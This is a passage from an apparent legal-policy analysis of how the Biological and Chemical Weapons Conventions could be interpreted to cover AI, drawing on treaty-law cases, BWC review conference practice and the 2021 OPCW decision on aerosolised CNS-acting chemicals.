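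The OPCW's Conference of the States Parties comes under conclusion 12 instead, because governments act there as members of an organ of an international organisation. Its decisions can still express an agreement on the CWC's meaning, subject to the organisation's own rules. Those rules allow voting, so a decision can pass without every member's agreement, as happened in 2021 with the decision on police use of aerosolised nerve-acting chemicals.

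UN lawyers define consensus as adoption without a formal objection, so a decision can be adopted by consensus without every government agreeing with its content. In 2002 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity were negotiating guidelines on invasive species. Australia formally objected, but the president declared the guidelines adopted anyway. The UN's Legal Counsel later advised that a government can join a consensus and still dissociate itself from the text. A government can also limit its acceptance. In 2011 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste agreed by consensus on how to count the ratifications needed for an amendment, and Japan put on record that it accepted this reading "only in this particular instance".

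The sponsors of a statement on AI would therefore have to listen to the speeches after the conference adopted it as well as to the debate beforehand. If a government joined the consensus and then announced that the text did not reflect its view of Article I, the conference would have adopted a declaration but not a subsequent agreement.

### Whaling in the Antarctic

The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) dealt with resolutions that a party had opposed. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". After the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, Japan ran two research programmes in the Antarctic under such permits. Australia sued over the second, JARPA II, arguing that the Commission's resolutions and guidelines were subsequent agreements or practice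 under Article 31(3), and that they had narrowed the exception so that researchers could kill whales only when no other method would do.

The International Court of Justice held that Australia overstated the legal significance of these documents. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not establish the parties' agreement. For example, the Whaling Commission had not reached consensus on a 1995 resolution that would have allowed the killing of whales for research only in exceptional circumstances. The resolutions and guidelines that did have consensus called on governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible, but did not require governments to use them.

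The strongly worded texts Australia relied on lacked agreement, and the texts that had agreement were too weakly worded to support its case. Sponsors of an AI statement could easily face the same problem, because the usual way to win over a reluctant government is to weaken the wording.

Majority resolutions still mattered, because the court found that the parties had a duty to cooperate with the Whaling Commission and therefore had to give "due regard" to its recommendations. Charlesworth, in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth*, agreed that negative votes prevent most resolutions on research permits from serving as evidence of the parties' agreement, but thought that resolutions adopted by vote still had some consequence. Japan lost the case anyway, because the court found that the programme's design was not reasonable for its stated research aims and that the programme breached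 three of the whaling rules.

### Amendment under Articles 39 to 41

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 sets a default procedure for multilateral treaties that lack their own. Every party must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may take part in the decision and the negotiations, and the amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it. The BWC and the CWC both have amendment articles, which take priority over this procedure. Article 41 lets a group of parties change a treaty among themselves alone. They may do so if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty neither provides for it nor prohibits it, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or duties or undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

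All parties must accept a subsequent agreement on interpretation, which then affects how courts and governments read the treaty for every party. Some treaties' rules allow an amendment to go ahead without the most reluctant governments, but under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention those governments remain bound by the original text.

Interpretations can be hard to tell apart from amendments because Article 39 does not require an amendment to take a special form. The Commission accepts that the line is sometimes "difficult, if not impossible, to fix", in the words of the British lawyer Ian Sinclair. It therefore presumes that parties who agree on how to read or apply a treaty intend to interpret it, not to amend it. In practice, states and courts give the parties a lot of room, and an interpretation shared by all the parties may even go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

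A treaty on dumping waste at sea illustrates how much room parties have for interpretation. In 1990 its parties resolved that the treaty was the right forum for dealing with the disposal of low-level radioactive waste in repositories under the seabed that are reached from the sea. Two legal scholars described this as effectively expanding the definition of "dumping". Three years later the parties amended an annex to ban the dumping of radioactive waste, and the Commission treats the amendment as confirmation that the 1990 resolution was a valid interpretation. The same sequence of an agreed interpretation followed by detailed rules would suit AI, but it worked for the dumping treaty partly because the parties can amend its annex by tacit acceptance.

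The presumption has limits. In a dispute over bananas, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an agreement on a treaty's "application" concerns how existing obligations apply and does not create new ones. In the whaling case, the ICJ observed that the Whaling Commission's recommendations could emphasise one of the convention's objectives over another but could not alter its object and purpose. The International Law Commission notes growing support for the view that states should not use informal means to get around a treaty's amendment procedure. One reason is that if officials at a conference can change a treaty by declaring what it means, the parliament that approved the original text has no say.

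Amendment by practice alone is the most doubtful route. The Commission's draft of the Vienna Convention would have allowed it, but the states that negotiated the final text deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. The European Court of Human Rights has nevertheless come close to accepting it. The European Convention on Human Rights originally permitted the death penalty. In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the court noted that all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing it in all circumstances, and that all but three of the signatories had ratified. The court found these figures, together with a consistent moratorium on executions, "strongly indicative" that the convention's text had changed. No AI rule has nearly that much support. The Commission also concludes that states and courts have not generally recognised amendment by practice.

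### Words whose meaning grows

Sometimes a treaty's existing words can cover something new without any further agreement. The leading case, *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009), concerned an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the San Juan River for purposes of "comercio". Nicaragua, which owns the river, argued that in 1858 the word had meant trade in goods, so it did not cover boats carrying tourists. The ICJ ruled for Costa Rica on this point. It presumed that the parties had intended the word's meaning to evolve, because "comercio" was a generic term, they must have known that its meaning was likely to change, and they had made the treaty to last for a very long time.

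Judge Skotnikov reached the same result by relying on the two countries' later practice, since Costa Rican operators had carried tourists on the river for at least ten years and Nicaragua had never protested. The difference would matter for a treaty on AI-related matters, because his approach requires years of undisputed conduct, while the majority's requires only a generic word and a long-lasting treaty.

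Both weapons conventions are of unlimited duration, and many of their key terms, including "develop", "equipment", "assist" and "peaceful purposes", are generic. Courts have favoured fixed meanings mainly for specific terms, such as the "mouth" of a river or the main channel in a border treaty. So "develop" can cover methods that nobody had imagined in 1972, and a court could reach the coverage statement's conclusion even if no conference adopted it.

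An evolving meaning still has to be a possible meaning of the words. "Equipment" might grow to include software, as "comercio" grew to include tourism, but the words "designed to use" would still exclude a model that only proposes genetic sequences. A term can also keep its old meaning when governments continue to read it that way. In *Eastern Airlines v. Floyd* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that "bodily injury" in a 1929 treaty on air travel did not cover purely mental harm. Some parties had proposed a wider reading over the years, but most had continued to understand the phrase as physical injury only.

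### Adding a number by interpretation

A threshold statement would go further than any of these examples because it would add a number to a text that has none. Two cases come closest to allowing this.

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, and the ban took effect three months after the law was signed. Indonesia, a major producer of clove cigarettes, challenged it at the WTO, partly under a rule that requires governments to leave a "reasonable interval" between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it. Trade ministers had decided in Doha in 2001 that this phrase normally means at least six months. In *US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the Appellate Body found that the ministers had not followed the WTO's own procedure for binding interpretations, because the responsible council had made no recommendation. But it still held that three months was too short,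 because the ministers' decision was a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a). The decision came after the treaty, and its wording expressed the members' agreement on what the phrase means.

The ministers' six-month figure worked because "reasonable interval" leaves the length of time open. The BWC similarly leaves the amount open when it refers to agents "in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A conference could plausibly agree that a certain amount of a given toxin normally exceeds what a clinic needs. But this wording covers quantities of agents and toxins, and a score on an AI capability test is not a quantity of either.

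The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is closer in function to a capability threshold, because the number it endorsed helps determine how much governments have to do. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to holding global warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the court treated two later decisions by the parties, the 2021 Glasgow Climate Pact and the outcome of a 2023 global stocktake, as subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a). On that basis, the court identified 1.5°C as the "agreed primary temperature goal" and used it to assess other obligations in the treaty. IISD's *ICJ sets legal benchmark for climate action* (2025) reports that the court adopted the opinion unanimously.

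ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) explains that the Paris Agreement already named 1.5°C as an additional effort beyond the 2°C goal. The parties' decisions made 1.5°C the primary goal, which shows that a conference can promote a number already in a treaty, not that it can add a new one. The BWC's text contains no figure for AI that a conference could promote.

The analogy fails in other ways too. The Paris Agreement is about temperature, and the 1.5°C goal rests on a scientific consensus on how to measure warming and what damage it does. The weapons conventions are about purposes, and there is no agreed measure of uplift from AI models. A country whose emissions are too high has to make more effort, but its power stations are not presumed illegal, as an AI system would be under the threshold statement. Finally, an advisory opinion does not bind states, although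 governments and courts give the ICJ's opinions great weight.

### A short test

The conclusions and the cases yield three questions to ask about any proposed statement on AI:

1. Have all the parties accepted it? A vote against it, or a statement dissociating a government from the text, leaves at most a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32.
2. Is it about what the treaty means or how to apply it? A list of options or a warning about risks is neither, even if every party supports it.
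3. Can the treaty's words bear that meaning, allowing for generic terms that evolve? If they cannot, the parties need an amendment or a new treaty.

The coverage statement would pass if no government objected. The threshold statement would fail the third question even if every government supported it, because the "types and quantities" test in Article I applies only to agents and toxins.

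## Additional understandings at Biological Weapons Convention review conferences

BWC members record their shared readings of the treaty in the final declarations of review conferences, in passages called additional understandings. The Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat, counts a passage as one if it "interprets, defines or elaborates the meaning or scope" of a provision, or gives instructions, guidelines or recommendations on implementing it. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), a guide for diplomats, quotes this definition. The label therefore covers both statements about what the treaty means and advice about what governments should do, a difference that matters for a passage's legal status.

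Before each conference, the unit compiles the understandings from earlier declarations into an overview arranged by article. The overview is only a guide, and the declarations are the authoritative text, according to *Background documents*, a reference page by VERTIC, a non-profit that specialises in treaty verification.

### From Article XII to a final declaration

Article XII of the BWC provides for one conference in Geneva, five years after the treaty took effect, to review how it is operating. The review must take new scientific and technological developments into account. The parties have nonetheless held nine conferences since 1980, and in 2011 they decided to meet at least every five years.

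A preparatory committee starts the process. For the 2022 conference, it met in December 2021 and April 2022, settled the dates, nominated the president and asked the secretariat for background papers, including the compilation of understandings and a paper on new science. Governments can also submit working papers at this stage, and had submitted 39 by August 2016, three months before that year's conference opened.

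The conference begins with a general debate. The Committee of the Whole, which is open to every delegation, then goes through the treaty article by article and collects proposals for the text. After that, the president negotiates a draft declaration in informal consultations, with help from diplomats who each handle a few articles. In 2006, Doru Costea, a Romanian ambassador, was responsible for Articles I to IV and XII. The rules also provide for a Drafting Committee, but it held no formal meetings in 2006 or 2022. On the last day, the full conference adopts the final document, which normally contains the declaration.

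Delegations often reach consensus by leaving disputes out of the text. In 1980 the United States suspected that an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had come from a weapons programme, but the parties set the matter aside until they had agreed on the declaration. In 1996 they left out Iraq's admission that it had violated the convention. A government that wants the 2027 conference to address AI would have a better chance if its proposed text did not accuse any state.

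Revill and colleagues also note that the parties have never carried out a systematic, in-depth review of science at these conferences, although Article XII calls for one. The parties have still agreed that Article I covers new science, because that requires no technical findings. But the lack of such a review would seriously hinder a conference that wanted to set a capability threshold.

### Voting when consensus fails

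The rules of procedure allow a vote, but Rule 28 requires delegations to first exhaust all efforts to reach consensus. If a matter of substance still comes up for a vote, the president must defer the vote for 48 hours and use the time to seek general agreement. If that fails, the conference votes. A text needs two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and the states in favour must also make up a majority of the states at the conference.

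In 2022, 137 states parties attended, so any text put to a vote would have needed at least 69 in favour. If 90 states had voted and the rest had abstained, 60 votes in favour would have been two-thirds of those cast, but too few for the text to pass.

Rule 28 has the same wording in the 2006 rules as in the BWC Review Conference's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference* from 1996. Sims (2002), in *Return to Geneva*, traces it to 1979, when the parties adapted the rules from the first review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and a treaty on seabed weapons. The 2022 conference adopted the rules in document BWC/CONF.IX/2. In August 2026 the chair of a BWC working group that uses them told delegates that they were the same as for previous BWC meetings, according to a United Nations transcript.

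No review conference appears ever to have voted on a matter of substance. Sims reports that consensus had always prevailed before 2001. Since then the parties have either reached agreement or dropped the disputed text. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) says that, by past practice, a special conference would also need consensus to reach an outcome.

The parties came closest to needing a vote in 2001. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that was negotiating a verification protocol. By some accounts, delegations had agreed on 95 per cent of the draft declaration. They adjourned for eleven months, during which Sims argued that voting as a last resort was better than repeatedly suspending the conference, and that another adjournment without a declaration would damage the convention's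 credibility. He accepted that a vote would be divisive, that it might encourage voting at NPT conferences, and that outvoting the United States could isolate it further. He proposed voting only on the disputed section and adopting everything else by consensus. When the conference resumed in November 2002, the parties gave up the article-by-article review and adopted only decisions about future work.

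Timing also makes a vote difficult. Sims calculated that, because of the 48-hour delay, a conference that closes on a Friday has to identify the issues for a vote by Wednesday. Disputes over a declaration tend to peak on the last day, which is too late for a vote.

A vote would also defeat the purpose of the coverage statement. Suppose that in 2027, 136 of 137 governments voted to declare that Article I applies whatever part AI has played, and one voted against. The conference would have adopted the statement, but it would not be a subsequent agreement, because that requires every party's acceptance. The vote would also record that one government rejected the reading, and that government might well be the one whose programme worried the others. A vote does less harm to a recommendation, such as a call for laws on AI developers, because its value lies in political pressure, which two-thirds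 of the conference can supply.

### How Article I kept up with science

| Conference | Article-by-article text adopted | Main point on the scope of Article I |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Yes | Article I had proved broad enough for recent developments |
| 1986 | Yes | Applies to developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology |
| 1991 | Yes | Covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans |
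| 1996 | Yes | Names molecular biology and genome studies too |
| 2001–02 | No | None |
| 2006 | Yes | Applies to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields |
| 2011 | Yes | Keeps the 2006 formula |
| 2016 | Yes | Keeps the 2006 formula |
| 2022 | No | None |

In 1986, when governments were worried about genetic engineering, the parties cited developments in that field, microbiology and biotechnology, and reaffirmed that the undertaking in Article I "applies to all such developments". They lengthened the list in 1996, then replaced it in 2006 with a general statement that Article I covers every new development in the life sciences and in any other relevant field.

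Dropping the list made the text broader but less specific. The phrase "other fields of science relevant to the Convention" leaves room to argue about which fields are relevant, and computer science was not an obvious candidate in 2006. A declaration that kept this general wording and named AI as an example would cover AI explicitly without narrowing the text.

The 2006 text also covers the "components" of agents and toxins. A laboratory that makes one gene of a pathogen, or one fragment of a toxin, may therefore come under Article I before it has a complete agent, whether or not an AI system designed the part. The term "components" is less useful for a design that exists only as a file, because a file has no quantity.

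### Understandings that added something

Some passages did more than confirm what the text already implied. Article III bans transfers to anyone, but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. In 2006 the BWC Review Conference reaffirmed that the article as a whole is broad enough to cover "any recipient whatsoever", whether international, national or sub-national.

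On a broad reading, this closes the gap in the ban on assistance, and a government would breach Article III if it knowingly helped a terrorist group to build a biological weapon. On a narrow reading, it adds little, because "recipient" is the treaty's word for those who receive transfers, and the next sentence of the declaration is also about transfers. The narrow reading fits the words better, but the broad reading fits the treaty's purpose better, and the reference to sub-national recipients would have little point if the parties had only states in mind. The choice matters for AI models because only the ban on assistance could cover them.

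The same passage calls for effective national export controls, which Article III does not mention, and for controls on indirect as well as direct transfers. These additions are clearer than the language on recipients, but they call for action rather than state what the article already requires.

The parties added even more to Article V, which itself contains only a general promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, if necessary through international procedures within the UN framework. In 1986 the review conference agreed that any party could call for a meeting of all the parties to discuss a problem. In 1991 it added that the depositary governments (Russia, Britain and the United States, which hold the treaty's official documents) must arrange an informal meeting within 30 days of a request and a formal one within 60.

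Cuba used this procedure in 1997 for its accusation about the crop pest, and Russia used it in 2022 for its allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting ended with an agreed finding, but the accused governments attended and responded, even though the treaty's text does not mention such meetings or their deadlines. A government that suspects another of using a biological design model in a weapons programme could already use the same procedure. The 2006 declaration describes Article V as a framework for resolving "any problem" in applying the convention, so governments would not need to settle beforehand whether the convention covers AI.

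### Political commitment or subsequent agreement

Views differ on whether additional understandings have legal effect. One view is that they are only politically binding, and the other is that at least some of them are subsequent agreements within the meaning of the Vienna Convention.

The best argument for the political view is how governments treat their declarations under the confidence-building measures agreed in 1986 and 1991. Parties are supposed to exchange information every year about matters such as high-containment laboratories, but the 2006 conference noted that only a limited number did so. In 2022 some delegations wanted to describe the declarations as "voluntary", according to daily reports on the meetings by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP). Others objected that review conferences had agreed the measures by consensus and that the text should reflect a political commitment.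 Even they did not claim a legal duty. Sims, who wanted the conferences to do more, also wrote of their "political authority" and of politically binding commitments.

Article XII also supports the political view, because it has the conference review the convention but doesn't empower it to interpret the text. WTO rules, by contrast, let ministers adopt binding interpretations. Incomplete attendance supports this view too. In 2006, 103 states parties took part, about two-thirds of the membership at the time, and a consensus among those present is not obviously an agreement among all the parties.

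The understandings can also be defended as subsequent agreements, which do not have to be binding. The parties only have to agree on what the treaty means, and in 2006 they declared that artificially created agents without a peaceful justification are "unequivocally covered by Article I". That declaration, which they have since repeated, seems to be an interpretation of the treaty. The International Law Commission treats the BWC's understandings as a leading example of how such conferences can produce subsequent agreements. The absence of some parties is a weaker objection than it seems, because every party can read the declaration, has several years to object before the next conference, and has good reason to do so if it disagrees about the scope of a weapons ban.

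The two views conflict less than their supporters suggest. A declaration can be politically binding, so that ignoring it breaks no law, and still contain a subsequent agreement that bears on how the treaty is interpreted. A government that ignored the 2006 call to encourage codes of conduct for scientists would disappoint the other parties without breaching the BWC. But if it built a weapon from a synthetic virus and claimed that Article I covers only natural ones, it would breach Article I itself, and the declaration would be strong evidence against its reading.

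The legal status of an understanding therefore depends mostly on which part of the secretariat's definition it meets. Passages that interpret a provision can be subsequent agreements if all the parties accept them, while passages that recommend action are normally political commitments. Recommendations still have some interpretive value, because it is hard to argue that a government violates the treaty by adopting a measure the parties recommended. "Declares" and "reaffirms that Article I applies" usually indicate interpretation, while "calls upon", "urges" and "encourages" usually indicate a recommendation.

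### What happened to the articles in 2022

The 2022 conference adopted no text reviewing the convention article by article. On the last morning, the president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, asked whether delegations agreed on the part of the draft that contained this review and the solemn declaration, an opening statement of shared political commitments. According to CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), many minutes of silence followed before Russia indicated that it could not agree. The afternoon version left that part out, a method Richard Guthrie calls "consensus by deletion" in the report. Delegations could not have voted on the disputed part that day, because Rule 28 would have delayed the vote until two days after the scheduled close.

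The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that the conference could not reach consensus on the draft declaration, and that the Committee of the Whole had failed to reach consensus on the compiled proposals four days earlier. The parties did adopt a programme of annual meetings and set up a working group, which decides only by consensus, on strengthening the convention.

The latest agreed reading of Article I is therefore the one from 2016. It has not lapsed, because an agreed interpretation stands until the parties replace it, even if a later conference does not repeat it. The 2022 document supports this, because in it the parties instructed the working group to take into account, as appropriate, "all documents agreed by the States Parties under the Convention", which include the earlier declarations. There is also a precedent from the 2001–02 conference, which produced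 no article-by-article text. In 2006 the parties reaffirmed the main earlier understandings.

Accounts of the conference don't suggest that its failure in 2022 reflected disagreement about Article I, though a government might argue that it did. Russia rejected a package that included every article, and CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) places much of the disagreement in Articles V and VI, on consultation and on complaints to the Security Council, after the Russian allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. Guthrie thought the loss of the solemn declaration was perhaps more important than the loss of the article-by-article review.

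When delegations accepted the words "other fields of science" in 2016, AI tools that design working proteins or viral genomes were still years away, and no delegation had to consider them. The phrase can still cover these tools, since general wording is meant to include developments its drafters did not foresee. But its age makes it weaker evidence of what governments think about AI in particular.

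### The four statements at the Tenth Review Conference

The next review conference, the tenth, must take place in Geneva by the end of 2027. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the annual Meeting of States Parties in December 2026 is due to set the dates. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which most developing countries belong, gave up its turn to preside in 2022 on the understanding that it would preside over the tenth conference.

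The coverage statement closely resembles past understandings. It concerns the scope of Article I, uses "reaffirms", and belongs next to the sentence on scientific developments that the parties have adopted three times. Naming AI would return to the style of 1986, when the parties named the technology that worried them most. The phrase "whatever part artificial intelligence has played" also follows the older wording on agents "regardless of their origin and method of production". If the conference agrees on any article-by-article text, the statement has a good chance of being included.

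The understanding on recipients is a partial model for the assistance statement, which would also spell out how far Article III reaches without changing its words. A sponsor could present an AI model as a new kind of help to the same range of recipients. The difficulty is political, because Western governments and some members of the Non-Aligned Movement have disagreed since at least 1991 about how export controls fit with Article X, which gives parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Much of the dispute concerns the Australia Group, an informal arrangement in which 43 participants coordinate their controls on sensitive exports. Revill and colleagues report that the dispute acutely affected the 2011 and 2016 conferences.

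Some delegations would see a declaration that supplying an AI system can be prohibited assistance as a new ground for refusing them technology. Past conferences addressed this concern by pairing each call for controls with a reminder that Article III must not restrict peaceful transfers. A declaration on AI would probably need the same reminder, and a requirement that the supplier knows about the weapon. With those additions, it would clarify the rule on knowingly helping a weapons programme, but it would not settle whether releasing an open-weight model counts as prohibited assistance.

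The prevention statement resembles the understandings on Article IV, which the BWC Implementation Support Unit summarised for a meeting of experts in *Previous agreements, understandings and proposals on enhancing national implementation* (2007). The most useful precedent concerns laboratory security. Article IV does not mention it, yet in 2006 the parties called for legislation to ensure the safety and security of agents in laboratories and during transport, to prevent unauthorised access. The reasoning was that a government cannot prevent weapons from being made if anyone can take the ingredients. A call to regulate developers of AI systems that could help to make those weapons rests on the same reasoning.

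The wording of the prevention statement would have to change. In 2006 the review conference called upon parties to adopt measures "in accordance with their constitutional processes", whereas the prevention statement affirms that the necessary measures *include* regulation of developers. That would make such regulation part of the treaty's meaning, and a government without such a law would be in breach. Sponsors would find it far easier to win consensus for "calls upon States Parties to consider". This would be a politically binding recommendation, which a ministry could cite when it asked its parliament for a law on AI developers.

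No past declaration contains a presumption of guilt like the one in the threshold statement. The closest text on Article I is a sentence from 2006 about experiments that release pathogens or toxins in the open air. The parties noted that such experiments are inconsistent with Article I, but only when the agents "have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They kept the general purpose criterion even for an activity that closely resembles weapons testing, so they seem very unlikely to drop it for software that vaccine researchers use every day.

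A threshold would fit better in the confidence-building measures. Governments must list laboratories equipped to handle the most dangerous pathogens in their annual returns, whatever the laboratories' purpose, and a listing does not imply that a laboratory is making weapons. Governments could agree to report AI systems above a defined capability level in the same way. Many governments neglect the returns, and in 2022 some delegations opposed even a proposal to include laboratories that a state runs outside its own territory. A reporting threshold would still be consistent with Article I, and a review conference could adopt it by consensus without an amendment.

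All of this depends on the conference agreeing on an article-by-article text, which it failed to do in 2001–02 and in 2022. Sponsors could protect a sentence on AI by placing it in the final document's separate section of decisions and recommendations, which was adopted both times. The sentence could still express an agreement on what Article I means, since the form of a decision doesn't matter. It would appear apart from the older understandings it builds on, so it would need to cite them. Without this fallback, another failure to agree could leave the 2016 text as the last agreed reading of Article I until 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner.

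## Decisions by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The CWC's members meet every year at the OPCW and can outvote an objector. In 2021 they used that power to interpret the treaty, deciding that police may not use airborne forms of certain chemicals that act on the brain. A statement on AI would have a better chance of passing there than at a BWC review conference, where one government can block it and its sponsors may have to wait five years to try again. However, a government that voted against the statement at the OPCW could deny that it was bound by it.

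### From proposal to vote

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member or the Executive Council may bring a question to the Conference of the States Parties. Sponsors can first ask the Council to recommend a draft, although Article VIII does not require this. The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all 41 members, so a draft needs 28 votes and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

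At the Conference, members should settle matters of substance by consensus as far as possible. If they cannot agree when an issue comes up for decision, the chair must defer the vote for 24 hours and use the time to look for a compromise. If they still disagree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting". The quorum is a majority of all members, or 97 of 193. Members cannot avoid the two-thirds rule by calling a question procedural, because treating a disputed question as procedural requires the same majority.

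Abstentions do not count as votes. If 60 states vote for a text, 20 vote against and 50 abstain, it passes with three-quarters of the votes, although fewer than half of the states taking part supported it.

Leanne Quinn of the CWC Coalition, a network of non-governmental organisations, summarised the 2021 session for The Trench. According to Quinn, the OPCW's secretary draws a name from a bag to decide which state votes first, and the others follow in alphabetical order. Some delegations leave the room, and the record lists them as not present. The OPCW's members held four roll-call votes at that session alone, whereas the BWC's members have avoided voting on matters of substance.

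Member states can request a special session instead of waiting for the yearly one. If a third of them (65 states) support the request, the session must normally open within 30 days.

### What the Conference may decide

The Conference may "take decisions on any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention". It oversees how members carry out the treaty, reviews their compliance, and can issue guidelines to the Council and the Technical Secretariat. It must also review scientific and technological developments that could affect the treaty, which gives it a reason to discuss AI.

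Article VIII does not mention interpretation, but the words "any questions" are wide enough to include what a term means, and the Conference could hardly review compliance without some view of what the treaty requires. Even if the Conference can adopt an interpretation, it cannot necessarily impose it on members that disagree. WTO rules expressly let ministers impose interpretations, but the CWC has no similar clause.

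Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with disputes over what the treaty means. The governments concerned must consult each other and try to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means. They can take it to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. The Conference and the Council may each ask the court for an advisory opinion on a legal question within the OPCW's activities if the UN General Assembly authorises the request.

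If members disagreed about whether publishing an AI model's weights can amount to assistance under Article I.1(d), two-thirds of those voting could send the question to the General Assembly, and from there to the court. The court's opinion would not be binding, but opponents would find it harder to dismiss than a vote by rival governments. The sponsors would also be taking a risk, because the court might decide that publishing weights is not assistance, which would leave them worse off than if they had not asked.

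### The 2021 decision on law enforcement

Article II.9 permits toxic chemicals, such as tear gas, for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" implies that law enforcement is wider than riot control, but the treaty does not list the chemicals that police may use for other law enforcement. A government could therefore develop an airborne anaesthetic and describe it as police equipment.

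The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, reported in 2018 that chemicals acting on the central nervous system do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation of the senses. The board also found that these chemicals can have a "very low safety margin" as aerosols, partly because they spread unevenly and people react to them differently. In 2002 Russian forces used such an aerosol to end a hostage-taking in a Moscow theatre, and more than 100 hostages died.

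Swiss ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn traced the effort to restrict these chemicals to a Swiss working paper of 2008 (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn*, 2021). Australia became another leading advocate in 2014. The following year 23 states asked all members to declare their national positions, and supporters repeated the request in later papers, including one for the 2018 review conference. The sponsors submitted a draft decision to the Executive Council in October 2019, according to a joint statement that the OPCW circulated. The draft had 32 sponsors when the Council adopted it in March 2021 and more than 50 by the Conference that November.

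In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the Conference "decides" that releasing these chemicals as an aerosol "is understood to be inconsistent" with law enforcement as a purpose not prohibited by the Chemical Weapons Convention. The members added that they were not addressing other permitted purposes, such as medicine and research, and that a device designed to cause harm by releasing such chemicals would be a chemical weapon.

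The members tied their reading to the current state of science and asked the Scientific Advisory Board for updates at least at every review conference. If chemists developed a reliably safe sedative aerosol, the members would have a reason to reconsider.

Switzerland requested a roll-call vote on 30 November 2021, and the members voted the next day. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. The votes against came from Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe.

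Despite the wide margin, the text would have failed if all 33 abstaining states had voted against it. That would have brought the opposing votes to 43, the minimum needed to block a text with 85 votes in favour. The supporters made up only 44 per cent of the OPCW's members, since many states were absent or did not vote.

### Interpretation or disguised amendment

The opponents' main legal argument was that the sponsors were amending the treaty without using the procedure for amendments. Iran, speaking also for China, Russia and Syria, pointed out in its *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) that Article II allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement as long as the types and quantities suit that purpose. The four governments concluded that each state may choose its own methods within that limit. They argued that the Conference had altered members' obligations, which only an amendment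 could do, so its decision was *ultra vires* (beyond its powers) and without legal effect. The CSTO (2021), a military alliance led by Russia, had argued earlier that year that the proposal needed an amendment, but only three of its six members voted against the decision, and the other three abstained.

Walker-Nederkoorn replied that the draft only reaffirmed how the treaty applies and created no new legal obligations. South Korea's delegate took the same position, and the United States described the draft as "affirming" an existing limit, in a statement that the OPCW circulated. But the Swiss government announced in a press release on the day of the vote, *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021), that the use of these chemicals in national law enforcement would "be forbidden". A reader would naturally infer that it had been allowed before.

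The two Swiss descriptions are compatible if the use was already unlawful and the Conference made that clear. The sponsors had a good textual basis for this view, because Article II requires the *types* of chemical, as well as the quantities, to suit the permitted purpose. If police cannot control the dose that each person breathes in, there is a strong case that the chemical is the wrong type for arresting people or rescuing hostages. The opponents relied on the same clause but treated the choice of type as a matter for each state, which would mean that the clause restricts little.

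In *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021), Russia also objected that the draft had no list of the chemicals it covered, that almost any chemical affecting the body involves the central nervous system in some way, and that "law enforcement" has no agreed international definition. After the vote, Russia's ambassador put the number of such substances at about 10,000, many of them used in farming and medicine, according to the news agency TASS.

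The lack of a list is not a strong objection, because the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon doesn't depend on a list either. The Conference also restricted one use of these chemicals, not their use in farming or medicine. The objection about unclear boundaries is stronger, because the decision depends on whether a chemical acts "primarily" on the central nervous system, and experts could disagree about borderline cases. Russia proposed agreeing on definitions and a list first, and then amending the treaty. That would have produced a more precise rule, but it would also have given reluctant governments more opportunities to delay.

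The Russian paper undermines part of the opponents' case. It accuses Western countries of having developed incapacitating chemicals for law enforcement, which it says contradicts the convention because such chemicals fall under the definition of chemical weapons. It also praises Germany and Switzerland for declaring in 2013 that their laws allow police to use only riot control agents. If developing an incapacitant for police use already contradicts the convention, it is hard to see how a decision against using one as an aerosol creates a new obligation.

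Finally, Russia argued that an "understanding" needs consensus. Ambassador Shulgin (2021) told the Council in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* that calling the text an understanding showed it was not a decision. The Conference's version has the heading "Decision" and uses the verb "decides", so it is a decision in form. Russia had a better point about agreement, since only 85 of the 193 states shared the understanding.

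### Whom the decision binds

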